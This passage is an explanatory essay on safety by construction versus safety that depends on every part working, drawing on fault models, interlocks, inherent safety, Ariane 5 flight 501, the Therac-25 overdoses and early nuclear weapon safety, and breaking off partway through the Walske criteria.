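# Safety by construction and safety that depends on every part working: architectural guarantees for autonomous systems

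## What it means for a system to be safe even when its parts fail

A design is safe by construction if a named unsafe action cannot occur under any failure in a stated set, whatever the untrusted parts do. Happy-path safety is weaker because it holds only when every component works and events stay within what the designers expected. Most everyday technology has only happy-path safety, which is enough for most purposes. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) distinguishes properties that people want "most of the time" from those they want "all the time". People tolerate a laptop that occasionally locks up much more readily than one that catches fire.

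Engineers learned to distinguish safety by construction from safety that depends on every part working, mostly after accidents involving chemical plants, aircraft, railways and reactors. The distinction applies with little change to software, including AI agents with access to a company's live data.

### The vocabulary of a lift

A passenger lift illustrates most of the terms. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a landing door standing open with no cabin behind it, even if nobody falls. A *failure* is the event in which a part stops doing its job, such as the cable snapping. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a failure from its cause, the *fault*, which can lie dormant until some input activates it. For example, a worn strand is a fault in the cable well before the cable fails.

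A *safe state* is a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. For the lift, it is a stationary cabin clamped to its rails. The lift is *fail-safe* with respect to its cable if a break in the cable puts it in that state. In the classic arrangement a break does this, because the cable's tension holds the brakes open and they close when the tension is lost. Engineers call this *passive safety*, meaning protection that relies on physical effects and needs no power, sensor, signal, software or operator.

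An aircraft at cruising height cannot stop safely as the clamped cabin can, so its flight controls have to be *fail-operational*, which means that they keep working after a failure. Designers usually achieve this by installing spares, which bring their own problems.

An *interlock* is a device that physically or logically blocks an action until set conditions hold. For example, a lift's interlock keeps the motor from running while a door is open. AIChE (2014), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, compares a sign forbidding workers to open a valve with padlocks on the valve, one for each repair worker, who holds its only key. The sign depends on everybody reading and obeying it, while the locks physically keep the valve shut. AIChE also describes a two-worker punch press that runs only when both operators push their two buttons each, so that nobody is in the way when it comes down.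 Interlocks can also be software, and the choice between hardware and software can affect safety. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that relied on software interlocks, injured patients with overdoses.

Calling a lift fail-safe means little without a list of the failures it is safe against, known as a *fault model*. A lift's brakes protect against a snapped cable, but not against a fire in the shaft or a mechanic who has wedged the brakes open. *Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post on software testing, gives an unusually explicit fault model for fault injection, a technique in which engineers flip bits in a running system's memory, or corrupt its compiled code, to see whether it does something unsafe. The model covers only bit-level corruption, so a program could survive every flipped bit and still contain a wrong formula.

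The *trusted part* is whatever must still work for the guarantee to hold, in this case the brakes and the rails. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", which may be accepted unthinkingly, or even unwillingly where there is no alternative, so calling a part trusted does not imply that it is trustworthy. One common way to keep the trusted part small is to add a *guard*, a simple component that checks an untrusted controller's commands and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system is an example.

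In software testing, the "happy path" is the default run through a program, on known input, with no errors or exceptions, such as a purchase where the customer's card is valid, the item is in stock and the network is up. According to CWDS's *Happy Path Test*, an entry in a Californian government glossary, the purpose of testing this path is to see a product work as designed, not to "break" it. This is a good first test, but it is not enough on its own for a program that controls something that can hurt people.

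### Removing a hazard and controlling it

Chemical engineers made a related distinction in the 1970s. In 1974 a plant at Flixborough in England, which held large quantities of hot cyclohexane under pressure, leaked some of it and caused a vapour cloud explosion. Three years later Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz later wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the usual procedure was to identify a plant's hazards and then add protective equipment to control them. He wanted designers to ask first whether the hazards had to be there.

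One example is a helium purifier that passes the gas over a bed of carbon cooled to −196°C. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon preferentially takes up the oxygen, and the mixture of carbon and oxygen can explode. An engineer could add an oxygen sensor, an alarm and an automatic valve, but all three would have to work to prevent an explosion. Or the engineer could replace the carbon with silica gel, which purifies less efficiently but does not burn, so the explosion cannot happen.

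The same reasoning applies to Bhopal, where methyl isocyanate leaked in 1984. The plant stored this chemical, an intermediate, for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used it up as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

Kletz distinguished inherent safety from passive safety. A water spray is active protection, since someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A non-flammable material is inherently safer than either. Dennis Hendershot, in a primer published by AIChE (2012), added a fourth category for procedures and training. He considered inherent and passive measures the most robust, though a plant needs all four.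 The boundaries are blurry, so a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction might count as inherent or passive, but Hendershot thought the label didn't much matter.

Advocates of inherently safer design admit that it has limits. A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard can increase another. In an example from AIChE, a village on high ground needs no dikes against the river, but its residents presumably have to carry water uphill. A more serious limit is that the dangerous property is often the useful one. Petrol is useful because it burns, and a robot arm has to move to weld, which means it can also hit someone. The hazard in such machines remains, so designers have to ask which failures the protection can survive.

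### The formal statement

Let U be the set of unsafe states. Let a failure pattern f be a full description of which parts fail, when and how, with "nothing fails" counting as one of the patterns. Write Reach(f) for all the states the system can get into if f happens, allowing for every input that its surroundings might supply. Then the system is safe for a set F of failure patterns if

for every f in F, Reach(f) ∩ U = ∅.

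A system is safe under a fault model F, the list of failures considered, if none of them can bring it into an unsafe state. Happy-path safety is the case in which F contains only "nothing fails".

A system that is safe for some F is also safe for any smaller set, so adding patterns to F always makes the claim stronger. Happy-path safety and safety by construction are therefore two ends of a scale. Civil aviation has a rule somewhere in the middle, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite as an example of defence in depth: no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure. There F contains every pattern with at most one fault in it. ("Scale" is slightly too neat a word. If one design survives power cuts and another survives flooding, neither F contains the other, and the definition does not rank them.)

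At the far end of the scale, F contains every conceivable failure. No machine that is physically able to do the harm can be guaranteed safe there, because if every part may misbehave in every way, the machine may do anything it is capable of. Kletz's approach can meet this standard because it removes the means of doing harm. Every other approach has to leave some failures out of F and trust that those failures won't happen.

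The definition doesn't mention probabilities, but it implies a bound on the probability of harm. If the system is safe for F, harm requires a failure pattern outside F, so the probability of harm is at most the probability that such a pattern occurs. A guarantee that omits many very unlikely patterns may therefore be worth more than one that omits a single likely pattern.

"Every input that its surroundings might supply" also rests on a large assumption about what those surroundings are. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety is a property of a system together with its environment, because the hazards are in the environment. They explain that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. An engineer who moves a safe component into a new machine has to make the safety argument again.

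Even for a tiny system, it is hard to list everything the guarantee depends on. Rushby studied the self-checking pair, a design engineers widely use to guard against random hardware faults. Two identical processors receive the same input and perform the same calculation, and a checker passes the result on only if they agree. If they disagree, the pair shuts down and some higher-level system takes over. An obvious problem is that both processors might break and produce the same wrong answer. To find less obvious problems, Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a design for ways to violate a claim, and added an assumption to rule out each violation it found.

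Rushby ended up with four cases. Apart from the obvious one, they all involved the component that copies the input to the two processors, which may be nothing more than a solder joint. If the joint's resistance lowers the voltage, one processor may read a 1 and the other a 0. The joint might then deliver two different wrong inputs that happen to produce the same wrong answer, a wrong input to the healthy processor while the broken one gets the right input and produces a matching result, or the same wrong input to both. Rushby considered the cases with two simultaneous faults improbable, and eliminated another by having the processors send their inputs to the checker along with their results. He left the last case, the same wrong input to both, for users of the design to consider. He assumed throughout that the checker was perfect, so the checker is the trusted part of the design.

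### A robot arm with a monitor and a brake

Suppose a robot arm works next to a walkway, and the unsafe action is swinging into it. One computer controls the arm. A second, the monitor, checks its commands and applies a brake when it detects a dangerous one. For illustration, suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours on average, the monitor misses 1% of them, and the brake fails 0.1% of the time.

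A dangerous command gets through if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it and the brake fails. The share that gets through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099.

Multiplying by 0.001 per hour gives about 1.1 in 100,000 per hour. One arm running day and night would swing into the walkway about once every ten years, and a company with a thousand arms would see this happen about every four days. The arm satisfies the aviation rule because no single failure can cause the accident. The remaining risk comes entirely from two things going wrong together.

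But the multiplication is only legitimate if the failures are independent. Suppose that the controller and the monitor take the arm's position from the same sensor, and that 10% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. Those commands get through every time:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01099 ≈ 0.11.

The rate is now ten times higher, at about 11 in 100,000 per hour, or roughly once a year for each arm. It also becomes hard to reduce. The table shows the effect of buying a monitor that misses only 0.1% of errors.

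| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that get through | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Independent failures, better monitor | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Shared sensor fault behind 10% of errors | 11% | 11 |
| Shared sensor fault, better monitor | 10.2% | 10.2 |

The better monitor removes more than four fifths of the risk when failures are independent, but only about 7% with the shared sensor. Nobody is likely to know a figure like the 10% in advance, whereas a monitor's miss rate is easy enough to measure on a test bench.

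Now suppose the company bolts a steel block to the base of the arm, so that the arm cannot turn as far as the walkway. The error rates of the controller, the monitor and the shared sensor no longer matter to the calculation, because the walkway would stay clear even if the controller issued a dangerous command every minute. F now includes anything that the software, the sensors, the monitor and the brake might do. The trusted part is the block, its bolts, and whoever checks after maintenance that the block is still there. Bolts sometimes shear, and somebody might fit a heavier arm than the block can stop. These failures have rates too, but they don't depend on bugs in the code, and an inspector can look for them with a torch and a spanner. The block also stops the arm from reaching that side when there is a good reason to, and it does not protect a person who climbs over to the arm's side.

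### Ariane 5 flight 501

The shared sensor is a case of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components that the designers had assumed were independent. The standard example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The design was nominally fail-operational, but the two units had identical hardware and software, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

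The software was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, the previous model. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the routine still ran for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers kept the routine so that the software would stay the same across both models. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number could not get that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

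About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, the number went over the limit in the standby unit, which registered an error and shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tipped more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke up.

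Both units were in working order, but they shut down because their specification required the processor to stop after any exception. That rule is sensible if exceptions come from random hardware faults, because the other unit is then almost certainly healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". In the terms used above, the design was probably quite good for its F, which included "one unit breaks" but not "the program is wrong", a failure that disables both units at once. The fault had been dormant on Ariane 4, and Ariane 5's new trajectory activated it.

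Engineers had found seven variables in the code that could cause such an error. They protected four and deliberately left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin. They were right for the Ariane 4 trajectory. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested against it. The Board thought that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

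ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* notes that one protection on the rocket, the self-destruct system, did fire correctly when the electrical links between the boosters and the core stage tore apart. It needed no attitude data from either unit because the break itself was the signal, as the loss of tension is in the lift.

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the two units, or for three units that vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines how much reliability this approach can justify claiming. A system of three voting versions fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion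 executions, or roughly once in 100 million hours at one execution per second. Without the assumption of independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found evidence against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and coincident errors were so much more common than independence predicts that they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Presumably some parts of a problem are hard, and different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Different programs may still be better than identical ones, but the experiment undermines the practice of multiplying their failure rates together.

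### What testing can and cannot show

Perhaps the designers could skip the argument about causes and simply run the complete system for long enough. The difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

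e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

A thousand hours without failure therefore supports a claim no better than about three failures per thousand hours. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, a typical target for the worst failures in aviation, the system would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years. These figures hold only if the test conditions match real use and nobody changes the software in the meantime.

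Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one in ten billion per hour. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing a single unit. Testing 10,000 units at once reduces it to 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a decent statistical test.

They also considered whether testers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier NASA experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the figure above only by coincidence.

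Testing the backup versions for independence does not help either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no coincident failures. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

Systems that act only rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems tend to take longer to process each input and someone has to establish whether every answer was right. It doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Bev Littlewood of City University in London took a similar view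 of software in general, writing in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. Very reliable software therefore does seem to exist, but testing cannot demonstrate that reliability before the aircraft enters service. They attribute the failures that have occurred to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. The software met its requirements, but the requirements did not fully deal with the hazards.

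## A radiation therapy machine with and without hardware interlocks

Two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, ran some of the same faulty code. The Therac-20 had circuits and mechanical interlocks that could block the beam regardless of what the computer did, so the fault blew fuses. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this protection, and the fault gave two patients at a Texas clinic fatal overdoses within three weeks of each other.

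In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and US and Canadian regulators' files. They learned almost nothing about the programmer, who wrote the Therac-25's software alone, in assembly language, over several years.

The Canadian state-owned company AECL and the French company CGR made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older CGR machine, the Sagittaire. The computer made the machine more convenient to use, but the hardware could work without it. AECL then designed the Therac-25 alone. It built the design around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protection. AECL had a commercial version ready in late 1982, and eleven clinics in the US and Canada installed one.

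### The turntable and the two beams

Both machines treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which they produce by firing the electrons at a target. On the Therac-25, a turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. The electron position holds magnets that sweep the narrow beam over the treatment area. The X-ray position holds the target and a cone-shaped flattening filter, which evens out the X-rays and absorbs most of them. A third position, called "field light", holds only a mirror, and a lamp shows the operator where the beam will fall. The beam should never come on while the turntable is in this position.

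X-ray mode needs about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode. Woudstra, Huizenga and van de Poel (1993), in *Possible leakage radiation during malfunctioning of a Sagittaire accelerator*, estimated the ratio for the Therac-20's parent machine. Electrons deliver about 20 times as much dose as the same number of X-ray photons. Losses in the target cost a factor of 2 and the filter a factor of 5, and the X-ray beam covers 1.3 times the area. Against that, each unit on the machine's dose counter stood for 1.6 times less dose in X-ray mode. Together these give

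20 × 2 × 5 × 1.3 / 1.6 ≈ 160.

The filter therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference. If the target and the filter are both out of the beam's path, the patient gets an electron beam more than a hundred times too strong, and if nothing spreads the beam, all of it hits a small spot. The unsafe action is firing the beam at the X-ray current when the turntable is not in the X-ray position.

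The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks that enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. On the Therac-25, three microswitches sent the turntable's position to the computer, and the same software moved the turntable and checked that it had reached the correct position.

### Tyler, Texas, March 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people who receive it.) The operator was experienced and typed quickly. Out of habit, she entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons. When she noticed, she moved the cursor up, corrected the entry, and pressed return several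 times to keep the other values. The screen marked the values as verified and displayed "beam ready", so she pressed B to turn the beam on.

After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the side of the machine listed the number only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed a dose of 6 units, but the operator had asked for 202. She pressed P to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, and the machine shut down again with the same message.

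The patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam came on again, and he then pounded on the door. The operator had not heard or seen any of this because the audio monitor was broken and the video display was unplugged. A doctor saw intense reddening and suspected an electric shock, and the clinic used the machine on other patients for the rest of the day. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. The man died of complications five months later.

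The display read low because the ion chambers, which measure the beam, saturate at such high intensities. The operator had little reason to doubt the reading. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in the accidents testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

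AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The clinic began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face, who died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. He had to practise, because the fault appeared only when the correction was typed quickly enough.

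### The race condition

The fault was a *race condition*, an error that depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the sequence from AECL's own description, which left some questions open:

1. The operator types "x" and moves to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and marks the data as complete.
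2. The data-entry routine reads one of the two bytes, loads the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds are over.
4. A delay routine, which runs several times while the magnets are being set, should notice the edit. But it looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off at the end of its first run.
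5. A different task reads the other byte, which now indicates electrons, and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finds the data marked as complete and lets the treatment go ahead.

The operator intended to use electrons, the screen showed electrons, and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. Apparently nothing in the program compared the settings with the turntable's position.

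AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards, or give any reason for disabling the key.

News of the accidents reached Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre that trained students on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that the students were editing the prescription in unusual ways, and certain sequences of edits set off the same bug as at Tyler. When this happened on the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. As long as those circuits worked, the code and the operator could both be wrong without harming the patient.

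### Yakima, Washington, January 1987

AECL was still negotiating its repairs with the FDA when a different software fault caused another overdose. While the Therac-25 waited for the operator to finish setting up, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. When this happened, the program skipped the check and continued, whereas on Ariane 5 a number too large for its format shut the computers down.

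On 17 January 1987, an operator at a hospital in Yakima used the field light to position a patient, then gave the "set" command just as the counter rolled over to zero. The turntable was still in the field-light position when the beam came on at full energy, with only the mirror in its path. The machine paused and the console displayed no dose, so the operator pressed P to proceed. The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

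A hardware check on the turntable's position would probably have prevented this accident, and AECL had known of the idea for more than a year. A consultant to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, recommended an independent position sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November. The sensor alone would probably not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for but the current was wrong. The clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. It checked the current from the electron gun and might well have caught the Tyler fault.

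| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Software fault | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Unknown | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown, possibly the counter | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Much lower than in 1987 | Unknown | Skin grafts and minor disability |
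| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Quick edit | Died of complications |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL repeated the fault | Quick edit | Died of the overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Counter | Died of complications, already terminally ill |

### One in 100 billion

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It correctly noted that software does not wear out. The only computer failures it counted were broken components and random disturbances from alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four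 in a billion, without justifying either number.

In the terms of the previous section, F included hardware faults but omitted software errors, as on Ariane 5. The testing could not have supported such numbers anyway. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had had 2,700 hours of testing, but he turned out to mean hours of use. By the rule given earlier, that much use without a failure supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 900 hours.

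AECL probably did direct harm with another of its safety figures. After the Hamilton overdose, the company blamed a microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and redesigned the switch arrangement. It then told clinics that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. The staff investigated the patient's heating pad instead of the accelerator. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they "did not believe" the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

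### The safeguards added afterwards

In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and Canada's regulator did the same. The recommendation lasted until August. AECL's final plan corrected both known faults, made 23 other changes to the software, and put back much of the missing hardware. A new circuit, independent of the software, cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. The old arrangement had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. A sensor showed operators the turntable's exact position. One interlock kept the beam off if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, and another ensured that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. After any fault in the dose measurement, the operator now had to re-enter the whole prescription.

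AECL also paid an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no way for the scanning and energy-selection routines to go wrong, but the final safety report gave this finding little weight because the code was so complex. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. Edward Miller of the FDA could not say that every software error was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. That confidence depends on the pulse detector, its threshold and the turntable interlocks, which are much easier to inspect than the program.

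### How far the comparison holds

The editing fault is the only one the two machines are known to have shared, and it led to a blown fuse on one and a lethal dose on the other. Accident records are unlikely to provide a much more direct comparison, but this was not a controlled experiment. The machines differed in design as well as in their interlocks, and nobody recorded how often the fault arose on each.

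Interlocks also have a drawback, because they can hide software bugs. Fuses at the Chicago centre had been blowing ever since it acquired its Therac-20, but nobody traced them to the software until patients had died on the other machine. The interlocks made the bug harmless, so it looked like an electrical nuisance. AECL reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode, which carried the bug into a machine without those interlocks. An earlier investigation of the fuses might have prevented the Tyler deaths, although AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared those routines, so the findings might not have reached the right people. The obvious remedy is to keep the interlocks and investigate every trip as if it had been an accident. Leveson and Turner recommend something close to this, with logs and a formal inquiry at any hint of a problem.

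Hardware protection also failed in three later accidents. The worst involved a Sagittaire, the machine from which the Therac-20 was derived, in Zaragoza in December 1990. *Informe sobre el accidente ocurrido en el acelerador lineal* (1991), a report by the Spanish nuclear regulator, CSN, describes how a short circuit sent too much current through the magnets that steer the beam. The beam bent off course, and the monitoring system detected no dose and correctly cut the beam off. The repair left the short circuit in place and raised the energy of the electrons until they bent less and the beam came back. From then on the machine delivered 36 MeV (million electron volts), whether the operator selected 7, 10 or 13. A meter on the console displayed 36 throughout, and the staff concluded that the needle had stuck.

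The scanning magnets were still set for the lower energies, so they concentrated the beam in the middle of the field. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, patients prescribed 7 MeV received about nine times the intended dose. The clinic treated 27 patients with electrons in ten days, and 15 of them died from the overexposure. That is more deaths than the Therac-25 caused, and the fault was not in software. The interlock had detected that the beam was missing, but when the repair restored the beam at the wrong energy, the interlock did not detect the error.

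In Rotterdam in 1988, another Sagittaire probably burned a prostate patient on the arm, chest and head, well outside the treatment area. Woudstra and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the accident, but they made the machine leak a large amount of radiation without tripping an interlock. The interlock for low dose rates was set at 20 units a minute, and a setting of 50 would have stopped the beam. Their suggestions included a lead shield along the beam tube, which needs no setting.

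At a Polish hospital in 2001, a faulty fuse made the dose monitor read low after a power cut, and staff responded by raising a limit on the machine's current. A safety interlock should have flagged the problem, but one of its diodes had broken. Five patients received overdoses. The IAEA does not say how long the diode had been broken, but such a fault can easily go unnoticed, because an interlock that never trips looks the same whether it works or not.

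### Reliability and safety

Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*, lists "confusing reliability with safety" among the causes of the Therac-25 accidents. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as evidence that it was safe. A machine is reliable if it consistently does its job and safe if it does no harm, so making it more reliable can make it less safe. A Therac-20 that blew its fuses three times a week was unreliable but safe. The Sagittaire in Zaragoza was also safe while its beam would not come on, and it became lethal after a repair restored the beam.

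Looking back after three decades in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that confusing reliability with safety made more sense when machines were mostly electromechanical. Engineers could test those machines almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use, so the remaining failures came from parts wearing out. Software doesn't wear out, so its errors are all design errors, and whether one is dangerous depends on the machine the software controls. Leveson reports that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and weapons still often replace hardware interlocks with software.

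The Therac-25 is a slightly misleading example of a software accident. Its faults were coding mistakes, whereas Leveson, like Bloomfield and Rushby, mostly blames flawed requirements for accidents involving software. A hardware interlock also helps when the requirements are flawed, but only if its designers understood the hazard better than the programmers did. Leveson and Turner also reject the idea that dangerous machines should do without software. They think some protection against software errors can be built into the program itself.

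Leveson is harsher about probabilities like AECL's. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases safety decisions only on verifiable evidence and so excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. At that rate it would have lost about 18 in the next 54 years, but it lost none that the programme covered. The difference is too large to be luck, though it does not show how much the rule about evidence contributed.

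## Preventing accidental nuclear detonation

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One hit the ground without a parachute and broke apart. The other landed by parachute, almost undamaged, after completing most of the steps that would have armed it in an attack. According to the National Security Archive (2022), centrifugal force pulled the lanyards between the cockpit and the bomb, and the opening parachute activated several other devices, including the battery.

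One switch in the "safe" position prevented the bomb from detonating. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of complete US nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". The bomb had four safety mechanisms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one was ineffective in the air and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more. The fourth was the switch, which Jones described as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

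The switch was a weak last defence. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a 28-volt signal from the aircraft drove many switches of this kind, so a short circuit could arm a bomb as easily as the crew could. A bored crew member playing with the control could also arm one. In 1962 airmen at an overseas base found four bombs with their switches in the armed position. Stevens (2001) writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that a colleague took seven months to trace the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft, which had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line.

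Before the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so an accident while the two were apart could not cause a nuclear detonation. This was in effect Kletz's approach. The military then moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material already inside. These were quicker to use and easier to maintain, and they could go on missiles, where nobody can insert a core in flight. Their safety depended on keeping electrical energy away from the detonators. Sensors for acceleration or air pressure gave only limited protection, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

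### The Walske criteria

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the numerical standard that US weapons still have to meet. Before a weapon receives its arming signal, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed

- one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and handling that designers expect
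- one in a million per accident in abnormal environments, such as a crash or a fire, where the weapon no longer has to work but still has to be safe.

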